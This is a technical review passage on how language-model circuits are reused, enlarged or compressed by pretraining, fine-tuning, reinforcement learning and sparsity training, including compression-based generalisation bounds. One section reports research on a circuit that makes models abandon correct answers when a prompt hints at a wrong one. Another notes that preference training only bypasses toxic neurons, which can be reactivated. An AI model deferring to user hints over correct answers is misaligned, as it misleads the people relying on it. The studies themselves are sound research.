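Tasks can share components without sharing a procedure, because some components may be necessary for almost everything a model does. Li and Subramani tested this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

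Their measure of reuse covers different inputs of the same task. For each of 1,000 prompts $i$, they took the top-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit $S_P$ consists of the components that appear in at least a share $P$ of these circuits. Then

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. If each prompt's circuit has 20 components and 15 of them belong to the task circuit on average, reuse is 75%. A component that every task needs raises this score as much as one that only this task needs.

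They therefore also measured specificity, which is how much more a task suffers from the loss of its own circuit than from the loss of another task's circuit. The table gives their results with $P$ set to 50%:

| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse across inputs | Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
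| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

At the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, a task's circuit is largely the same from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without sharing any neurons. Circuits made up of individual neurons barely overlapped between tasks, except between the two sets of science questions.

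Li and Subramani argue that earlier work on overlap, including that of Merullo and colleagues, can't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. The objection applies to the 78% figure but is weaker against the repair experiment, which tested what the shared heads do. The low overlap with the year and capital tasks also suggests that the heads shared between names and colours aren't needed for every task.

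The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret because a circuit with 10% of a model's neurons has more than 20,000 of them. That is probably far more than any of these tasks requires, and the unimportant ones may vary from prompt to prompt. Even the smallest circuits that Li and Subramani tried, at 1%, had more than 2,000 neurons. Ablating the few neurons that did recur reduced accuracy much more than ablating an equal number of random neurons. The difference averaged about half of the model's original accuracy.

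Indirect object identification was an exception. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the prompt. High reuse across inputs can therefore reflect what the prompts have in common rather than how the model solves the task.

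The same neurons may recur more in subject-verb agreement, since Pythia-1B's final circuit also worked with new nouns and verbs. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that the most important edges for different versions of a task overlapped by an average of only 0.30 to 0.66.

### Ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B

Li and Subramani also measured reuse across inputs during the training of OLMo-2-1B. They used eight checkpoints from its main training run of about 4 trillion tokens and two from the final stage, which adds about 51 billion tokens of selected text while the learning rate falls. They scored attention heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG and counted a component as reused only if it appeared in the circuits for at least 95% of a task's prompts.

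Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44–67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main run, reuse was 19–26% for indirect object identification and below 20% for the other tasks. The final stage raised reuse to 30–33% for questions about colours but lowered it to 7% for indirect object identification.

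The model couldn't yet do most of the tasks when reuse was highest, so the decline may not show that training reduces reuse. Its accuracy on addition, science questions and colour questions stayed near chance for most of the main run. The components that recurred early may have processed the prompt without solving the task. The strict threshold could also exaggerate the decline, since a component no longer counts as reused if the share of prompts that use it falls from 96% to 94%.

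Indirect object identification gives the clearest results on whether the recurring components mattered. Li and Subramani compared ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components. They defined necessity as the extra accuracy lost from ablating the circuit, divided by the model's original accuracy. With larger circuits, containing 30% of components per prompt, necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens of training until the end of the main run, but only 9–13% after the final stage.

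The fall may mean that the model had come to use different components for different prompts, or had gained spare heads that could take over. It could also mean that random ablations had become more damaging, because the score subtracts their effect. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 heads and blocks, and Li and Subramani note that removing a handful at random already lowers its accuracy substantially. The final stage changed both the text and the learning rate, so the experiment can't show which caused the fall.

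### Combining two facts

It is hard to tell whether two inputs to a language model rely on the same stored knowledge. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) made this easier in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by training eight-layer transformers on invented facts. In one experiment, the facts linked 2,000 entities by 200 kinds of relation. The model also had to learn to combine two facts. For example, it should conclude from "Ann's boss is Ben" and "Ben's birthplace is Oslo" that Ann's boss was born in Oslo.

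The model saw every individual fact in training, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combination. It fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it got at most 9.2% of new combinations of the other facts right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. Even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to combine the facts in the 5%.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts and used the model's output matrix to read its intermediate states as words. By layer 5, the model had looked up Ann's boss and represented "Ben" in the residual stream. The later layers then looked up Ben's birthplace. "Ben" was already present at layer 5 before the model generalised, but at first it had little effect on the answer. Its effect grew during grokking, which suggests that the model was building the second lookup.

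The two lookups happen in different layers, which have separate weights. The later layers can't retrieve a fact stored in the earlier ones, so the model needs a second copy of any fact it uses in the second step. If a fact never appeared in a combination during training, storing that copy would not have reduced the training loss.

Even with two copies of the facts, the generalising circuit stores much less than a memorising one. When the training data has nine combinations for every fact outside the reserved 5%, a memorising circuit must store 40,000 facts and 342,000 combinations, or 382,000 items. The generalising circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 facts, or 80,000 items. Wang and colleagues use this count as a rough measure of efficiency. They found that stronger weight decay sped up generalisation, as the efficiency theory predicts.

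They also found that generalisation came sooner with more combinations per fact, but that adding facts and combinations in the same proportion made no difference. They therefore suggest replacing the idea of a critical dataset size with that of a critical data distribution. The two ideas are compatible, because the generalising circuit in modular addition stays the same size as the dataset grows, whereas here it also has to store the extra facts.

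The same architecture did better at comparing two entities, for example by age. It retrieved both ages in the earlier layers, each at its entity's position, and compared them in the later layers. A transformer applies each layer's weights at every position, so one stored copy of the facts served both lookups. The model again generalised late, but it also succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a comparison.

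Wang and colleagues then made the last four layers share weights with the first four, so that facts stored for the first lookup were available for the second. With this change, the model learned to combine the reserved facts, though much more slowly than the other facts. Without weight sharing, training had produced reuse across inputs only where the architecture allowed it.

### Whether training increases reuse

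Grokking increases reuse across inputs because a single procedure replaces many separate answers. For language models, the most relevant evidence comes from models trained on several languages, where each language is somewhat like a separate task.

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) scored neurons in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M by how well their activations predicted that a sentence contained a concept such as "house" or "earthquake". Between steps 1,000 and 400,000, the scores for different languages became more alike. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute this to limited capacity, which favours one shared representation of a concept over a separate one for each language. When they manipulated concept neurons identified from Spanish text, a model with this alignment produced coherent English text about the concept. This suggests that the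 shared neurons affected the model's output rather than merely correlating with the concept.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in the attention heads that BLOOM-1b7 uses to match verbs to their subjects. Across eight checkpoints, the importance of each head tended to become more similar between languages. Some of this increase may only reflect the model learning to conjugate verbs, because head scores are noisy while the circuit is still weak, and noise lowers the measured similarity. In the finished models studied, circuits overlapped most between languages whose verbs change with the subject. The circuits for English were closer to those of these languages in the third person singular, where English verbs also change.

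Other results are less consistent. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that a score for sharing between languages rose from 0.13 to 0.79 in BLOOM-1b1 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In BLOOM-560M, where Riemenschneider and Frank saw alignment grow, the score never exceeded 0.26. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), two languages shared fewer active neurons at later steps of exposure. The proportion they shared could still have risen, because each language may also have come to use fewer neurons.

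*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) found that the ratio of shared to language-specific neurons rose from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. These are separate models with different training, so the trend can't show how the ratio changes during a single training run.

Training therefore seems to increase sharing between languages in some models, but there is no good evidence that it generally increases reuse across tasks. Merullo and colleagues studied only finished models, and Li and Subramani studied training checkpoints but measured reuse across inputs rather than tasks.

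To show that reuse across tasks increases during training, researchers would need to compare checkpoints at which the model can already do both tasks. They would also need to account for chance overlap, which grows with circuit size. Two random 27-component circuits in OLMo-2-1B would share about three components, while two 82-component circuits would share about 25. Overlap would have to grow more between related tasks than between unrelated ones, because otherwise the model might just be relying more on general-purpose components. An intervention like the repair experiment would also need to show that the shared components do the same job in both tasks.

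## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training for sparse circuits

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and many then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. Neither method is designed to produce small circuits, and neither does so reliably. Training that explicitly encourages sparsity does reliably produce smaller circuits, often with only a slight loss of performance, so many language models probably have larger circuits than they need.

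### How fine-tuning changes a working circuit

Fine-tuning can improve a circuit and enlarge it at the same time. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, with sentences like "The apple is in Box F", and then asks what one of the boxes contains. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

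| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (original model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

In the two arithmetic models, the original 72-head circuit did better than the whole of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had made those heads more effective. The circuit still couldn't match the full arithmetic models, which shows that fine-tuning had also brought in other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched these two models afresh, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72. The circuits clearly grew rather than shrank, though the exact increase is uncertain because the method ranks heads without giving a natural cut-off.

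Fine-tuning a model on the task itself may reorganise its circuits more. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on several tasks and searched for circuits during the process. The importance of the attention components changed much more than that of the MLP components, even on tasks the models had already mastered. The measure adds up the absolute change in every edge's effect, so it also rises when the same edges become stronger. But Chen and colleagues also report that many of the most important components were new.

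The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old heads could still do the box task, and those heads might be able to even in a model that has come to rely on others. They also used models fine-tuned on conversations or arithmetic, which didn't directly train the box task.

### Bypassed circuits usually remain

Fine-tuning can make a behaviour disappear without deleting the circuit behind it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, showed this in small transformers whose original abilities they knew. In one experiment, a network that could count one letter in a string was fine-tuned to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If there are always three more b's than a's, the network can count the a's and add three.

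Jain and colleagues call such an added step a wrapper. Wrappers often involved only a few weights or neurons. Removing these, or training a little more on the original data, restored the original ability. The old circuit was therefore still there, and the new behaviour depended on it.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in GPT-2 medium. They identified neurons whose outputs promote insults and swear words, then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The average toxicity of the model's output, scored by an automated tool, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

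DPO hardly changed the neurons but made tiny changes throughout the model, which together shifted the residual stream $r$ away from the directions that activate them. If a neuron's input, $r \cdot k_i$ in the earlier formula for an MLP block, is 2 and the shift subtracts 3, the input falls to −1 and the neuron goes from strongly active to almost inactive with the same weights. Lee and colleagues could easily reactivate the neurons and make the model toxic again.

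A bypassed circuit is easy to mistake for a compressed one. Nearly inactive neurons contribute little on ordinary prompts, so a circuit search could omit them and return a smaller circuit, even though the network would still contain them and its description would be no shorter.

### A circuit that fine-tuning switches on

Post-training can also bring an existing circuit into use. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies why models abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." It uses four kinds of hint, including an irrelevant fact about the wrong option and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.

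In three fine-tuned models, the same eight heads were largely responsible for all four. Replacing these heads' activations with their activations without the hint reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, while doing the same to eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In a fourth model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

Pretraining seems to have created this circuit. Gupta and colleagues copied the original model's query and output weights for the heads into the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model's tendency to follow hints barely changed. (Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream.) Most of the original models also followed hints when given the questions as plain text. They rarely did so in a chat format, mainly because they rarely answered correctly in that format.

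Fine-tuning the original Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering users, none containing hints, was enough to make it follow hints in chat format. Resetting the eight heads identified in Meta's fine-tuned version then reversed 54–73% of the changed answers. Fine-tuning had apparently activated an existing circuit in a new setting.

A final stage of reinforcement learning made hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between models from before and after this stage. For hints that suggested an answer, the swap moved the hint's influence in each model 61–73% of the way to its level in the other. The stage therefore changed how strongly the models used the circuit, largely by changing where these layers attended. They didn't measure whether the circuit grew or shrank.

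### Reinforcement learning spreads importance over more connections

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Online methods, such as PPO and GRPO, keep generating new answers with the current version of the model, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after this fine-tuning. They used mathematics problems that both versions solved with answers of similar length. For each problem, they used gradients to estimate how much setting each edge to zero would change the loss, and calculated three measures from these scores.

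Activation intensity is the average absolute score. Kurtosis shows how far a few extreme scores stand out from the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of }(W-\mu)^4}{\big(\text{average of }(W-\mu)^2\big)^2} - 3$$

where $W$ is an edge's score and $\mu$ is the average. If one edge in 1,000 has a score of 1 and the others have 0, the kurtosis is 995. If ten edges have a score of 1, it falls to 95. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, so a lower kurtosis suggests that importance has spread to more edges.

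The third measure, information complexity, is the entropy of the distribution of absolute scores across bins. For newly learned facts, Ou and colleagues instead calculated entropy from each edge's share of the total importance. If all edges are equally important, Ou and colleagues' entropy is at its maximum, but information complexity is zero because every score falls into the same bin. Information complexity therefore measures how varied the scores are, and it can fall even as importance spreads more evenly across edges.

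The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the longest portion of the answers that Zhang and colleagues could analyse for each model:

| Model | Method | Change in intensity | Information complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO (online) | +13% | 0.14 → 0.32 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral | PPO (online) | +20% | 0.17 → 0.27 | 316 → 218 |
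| Distilled Qwen | GRPO (online) | +15% | 0.16 → 0.26 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 0.11 → 0.13 | 781 → 673 |

Online reinforcement learning mostly raised intensity and complexity and lowered kurtosis, with a few exceptions when the analysis used only short portions of the answers. DPO also lowered kurtosis, but its effect on the other two measures was weak or inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues think online methods engage more connections because the model keeps trying different solutions. But they tested DPO on only one model, so the difference could partly reflect that model or its training data.

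These results are evidence against compression, but they don't show that circuits grew. Zhang and colleagues did not search for the smallest set of edges that could solve the problems. Importance also remained very concentrated, with the kurtosis of the scores staying in the hundreds, on a scale where a normal distribution has a value of 0.

A replication in August 2026 supports only part of the pattern. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and logic using GRPO, with and without a penalty that discourages different tasks from depending on the same components in the same proportions. Intensity rose and kurtosis fell with both methods. But information complexity stayed high with the penalty and nearly collapsed without it, although the models were about equally capable (in one matched pair, average accuracy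 was 41.7% and 40.4%). A model evidently doesn't need high information complexity to benefit from reinforcement learning.

Tan and colleagues also argue that a component can be very active without causing the improvement, for example because its output points in a direction that has little effect on the answer. They therefore prefer to measure how sensitive the probability of a correct answer is to each component.

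The effect on the number of components may also depend on the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads that became important and then unimportant again during GRPO. In Qwen2.5-Math, the final set of newly important heads was small. In Llama-3.2, many more heads became active later in training, possibly because the model started out weaker and had to improve a wider range of skills.

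### Circuit Condensation

Training can shrink a circuit much more reliably when that is its explicit aim. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from a finished model and one behaviour, such as indirect object identification. The method freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable changes to them. It then repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by importance, using a version of EAP-IG.
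2. Cut the 30% with the lowest scores. A cut edge carries its activation from the altered prompt, as in other circuit searches.
3. Train the adapter until the model, using only the remaining edges, gives nearly the same output probabilities as the original.
4. Accept the result if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points, with or without the cuts, and perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, restore the previous version and try a smaller cut.

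Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The third step trains the adapter to match the original model's probabilities instead of the right answers, because the adapter might otherwise learn a new way to solve the task.

The cuts shrink from 30% to as little as 5% after repeated failures. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges, so reaching about 14 would take 14 successful cuts of 30%. Gradual cutting matters most for the smallest circuits. Senthil Kumar tried making a single cut to the same final size, then training the adapter for up to four times as long as in a normal round. With this method, circuits of 16 edges or fewer had a median accuracy of 2.6%, compared with 96.5% for gradual cutting.

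The experiments covered four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, which makes 32 settings. In each, Senthil Kumar compared the condensed circuit with the smallest circuits that other methods found at a similar accuracy:

| Method | Average size relative to the condensed circuit | Settings where the condensed circuit was smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching on the original model | 18.4 times | 31 of 32 |
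| EAP-IG on the original model | 8.1 times | 30 of 32 |
| The condensation loop without any training | 7.4 times | 29 of 32 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning followed by EAP-IG | 4.7 times | 28 of 32 |

The most important control, in the third row, uses the same ranking, cuts and stopping rule but keeps the weights frozen. Its circuits were still 7.4 times as large. The search procedure alone did little better than EAP-IG, so the reduction came mainly from changing the model.

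Ordinary fine-tuning on the task shrank the circuits only by about half. It also concentrated importance on fewer edges in 23 of the 32 settings, whereas online reinforcement learning spread importance out in Zhang and colleagues' models. Senthil Kumar also tried reinforcement learning, but the results on these short-answer tasks were inconclusive. Training the adapter without cutting any edges left importance about as spread out as before.

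The reduction averaged about 18-fold for indirect object identification and for repeated sequences, but only 5.1-fold for subject-verb agreement and 2.7-fold for completing the documentation of Python functions. The method did worse than EAP-IG in two settings, keeping 453 edges to EAP-IG's 240 for agreement in GPT-2, and 1,877 to its 798 for Python documentation in Qwen3-0.6B. These failures probably reflect the procedure rather than a lower limit on circuit size, because the original models already contained smaller circuits that were accurate enough.

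Even some successful runs stopped before the circuit was as small as it could be. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in each of the 19 circuits that had 13 edges or fewer. Eleven couldn't be made smaller without failing the accuracy test, but in the worst case the method had kept 12 edges when three were enough. In another comparison, training the cuts and the adapter together usually failed to produce a valid circuit, but five of the 12 valid circuits it produced were smaller than the condensed ones.

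Condensation simplifies one behaviour without changing the others. After Senthil Kumar condensed indirect object identification, a search with the model's weights frozen found circuits for it that were typically one-sixteenth of their previous size. Circuits for the other three behaviours typically stayed the same size.

### Training with most weights set to zero

A more radical approach is to make the whole network sparse during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discourages a network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

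They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of units that reached a given loss, replacing all other activations with their averages. The main threshold was a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

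The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. The circuit has nine edges, and its units have only 41 connections in total, so they contribute little to other computations.

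Sparsity makes a model of a given size less capable. Gao and colleagues improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size by making the network wider. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar capability, and the method was hard to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also lists unstable training as a main limitation. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to compete with the most capable ones.

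### Making attention sparse after pretraining

It is cheaper to make only the attention sparse, and to do so in a model that already works. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add an on-off gate to every connection between two tokens in every attention head. The gate between tokens $i$ and $j$ is open with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

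where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key, the two lists of numbers whose match normally determines how much attention token $i$ pays to token $j$. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas ordinary attention always lets a little information through.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss $L$ at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\,\sum p_{ij} + \lambda\,(L-\tau)\Big]$$

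The pressure towards sparsity adjusts during training to keep the loss near its target. $\lambda$ rises when the loss is above the target, which shifts training towards better predictions, and falls when the loss is below it, which lets training close more gates.

The sparse GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, with a target loss of 3.50, compared with the original model's loss of 3.48. The sparse OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with a target of 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original. Draye and colleagues looked for the components that accounted for 90% of each model's preference for the right answer. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, this circuit had nine heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. Across all tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than those of the original models.

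The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in connections. Closing over 99% of a model's connections limits how many a circuit can use, so circuits with fewer connections are partly a direct result of the method. The training didn't directly penalise the number of heads or refer to any of the tasks.

### Why ordinary training leaves larger circuits

Many of these models could have used smaller circuits than ordinary training produced. Circuit Condensation gives the clearest evidence, because it starts from a trained model, keeps the same architecture, and uses a control with frozen weights to rule out a better search for circuits as the main explanation. Sparse attention supports the same conclusion for a wider range of behaviours. The parity networks discussed earlier also stopped at six or eight neurons when four would have been enough.

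Weight-sparse transformers are weaker evidence on this point. They match an ordinary model's loss only with a much wider network and far more computing power, so they can't show that the ordinary model could have used such small circuits.

The smaller circuits also increase the model's loss. Raising the loss from 2.25 to 2.29 increases perplexity by about 4%, and condensation raised perplexity by a median of 9% on a set of Wikipedia articles that the method hadn't used. Ordinary training minimises the loss, so it may keep components that help only slightly or only on rare text. No one has shown that all of a model's circuits could be condensed at once. Condensing the circuit for one behaviour may be easy because the rest of the network remains as large as before.

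Still, if ordinary pretraining pushes circuits to become smaller, the push must be fairly weak to leave so much room for reduction. The agreement circuits in Pythia may have shrunk a lot and still be far from the smallest possible size.

### Whether the retrained model uses the same mechanism

A smaller circuit in a retrained model explains the original model only if both models work the same way. Senthil Kumar's method copies the original's outputs, which doesn't guarantee that the internal steps are the same.

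Several results suggest that condensation builds on the original mechanism. In a typical run, every edge in the condensed circuit was also in the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. They also helped to predict its mistakes. Given one example that the original model got right and one that it got wrong, a condensed circuit typically identified the mistake 89% of the time, compared with 65% for an equally small circuit in the frozen model. However, this comparison was possible in only 11 settings.

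The best test of the internal steps comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues had worked out the roles of 26 heads. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of those. It kept all three of the main heads that copy the right name but dropped three of the eight spare heads. Senthil Kumar then changed the signal that keeps the copying heads from copying the wrong name. This changed the answer as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the original model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the known algorithm more closely, perhaps because retraining removed other routes to the answer. It seems to be a simplified part of the old mechanism.

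In weight-sparse transformers, the small circuit may not accurately describe even the sparse model it came from. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the masks used to select a circuit could create mechanisms the full model didn't use. In one test, Drori changed the task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which made no sense in the sentences used. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate, compared with about ten units for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she".

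Another test used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name also gave the right answer. Many of the resulting circuits used this shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have used a better method.

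Drori mostly replaced activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made the problem worse. The results show that a search can produce a small, accurate circuit by changing what the components do. They don't imply that sparse training itself fails, because they concern the search for circuits.

Swapping activations between models would be a more direct test of whether retraining preserves a mechanism. Prakash and colleagues inserted activations from the circuit in their fine-tuned models into the same heads of the original Llama-7B, which then tracked objects better, so the models must have represented the information in compatible ways. Researchers could run the same test on a condensed model and its original, one step of the circuit at a time.

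## Whether compression explains generalisation

A short rule that fits every example seems more likely to work on new ones than a long list of answers. This makes compression an attractive explanation for generalisation, but the explanation can mean four different things:

- Compression accompanies generalisation, so networks become simpler as they start to handle new inputs.
- Compression predicts generalisation, so a network's size or norm reveals how well it will do on new inputs, or when.
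- Networks need compression to reach a solution that generalises.
- Networks need compression to keep such a solution.

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, if a network's norm falls as it generalises, weight decay could be causing both, or generalisation could be causing the fall. Most of the experiments also measure parameter norm rather than circuit size or description length, so they test only one kind of compression.

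### How often the two go together

When a network groks with weight decay, its norm usually falls before it generalises. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracks the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it memorised the training data.

Networks with the same setup also tend to generalise at similar norms. When Truong and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold at a weight decay of 3, the time to generalise changed sevenfold, but the norm at generalisation stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. That norm did depend on other settings. It was about 63 at a weight decay of 0.3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus in the addition task rose from 29 to 97. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks of equal width generalised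 at a similar norm, although the choice of activation function changed how quickly they reached it.

Other kinds of compression are less closely tied to generalisation. The circuits for shortest paths and for subject-verb agreement kept shrinking after the networks had learned those tasks, and whole Pythia models needed more precision as training went on.

### Forecasting when a network will generalise

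In the 14 delayed runs, the norm at the end of memorisation had almost no relation to how long the network took to generalise (a rank correlation of 0.06). Networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner, but weight decay and the learning rate largely determine how fast the norm falls, so knowing that rate may add little to knowing those settings.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* uses a more selective measure, which has a similar problem. It estimates the norm of only the part of the weights that, to a first approximation, has no effect on the training outputs. By the end of training, this norm was lower in every setup that grokked than in every setup that only memorised. At epoch 300, however, it was 31.3 in runs with a weight decay of 0.0001, which was higher than in some setups that never generalised. A single threshold at that epoch therefore couldn't have been used to predict which setups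 would generalise.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes measuring the spectral entropy of the network's internal representation instead of the norm of its weights. In a comparison that controlled for the norm, a fall in this entropy was the more immediate sign of generalisation.

### Guarantees from a short description

Learning theory offers another kind of prediction, an upper limit on the loss for new examples. If a network can be written down in $C$ bits, then

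$$R \le \hat R + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss on new examples, $\hat R$ is the average loss on $m$ independent training examples, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Few descriptions are short, so any of them is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck. This argument requires researchers to choose the coding scheme without looking at the training examples.

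Suppose a classifier gets 2% of 50,000 training examples wrong. With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives:

| Description length | Added to the training error | Guaranteed error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8.4 points | at most 10.4% |
| 10,000 bits | 26.4 points | at most 28.4% |
| 100,000 bits | 83.3 points | at most 85.3% |
| 1,000,000 bits | 263 points | none |

The last bound is vacuous, because no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. Modern networks of this kind have far more weights than training examples, so a useful bound requires drastic compression. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues introduced an influential approach based on the fact that trained networks largely absorb random noise added inside them. This let the researchers compress the networks and prove a bound for the compressed versions.

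Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful bounds for language models. They treated each document as one example, because the tokens within a document aren't independent. They then trained a version of GPT-2 small that was compressed from the start. It kept its random starting weights, which anyone can regenerate from a seed, and a short list of trainable numbers determined all the changes to them. The table gives losses in bits per token, on a scale where random guessing scores 15.62:

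| | Compressed GPT-2 | Ordinary GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss | 12.12 | 70.76 |
| Measured loss on held-out text | 10.53 | 4.35 |

The ordinary model predicts text far better than the compressed model, which often writes ungrammatical text. But only the compressed model has a meaningful generalisation bound, so anyone who used the bounds to choose between them would pick the worse model.

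In a follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) close much of this gap by counting tokens instead of documents. Rounding 70 billion weights to two bits each gives a description of 140 billion bits. With ten million documents, the square root in the formula would be about 70, but with 1.2 trillion tokens it is about 0.2. The paper therefore gives useful bounds for versions of LLaMA2-70B that still write good text and differ from the original only in having rounded weights.

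This guarantee covers new continuations of contexts in the training text, but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the guarantee is still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts.

### What a bound on a compressed network says about the original

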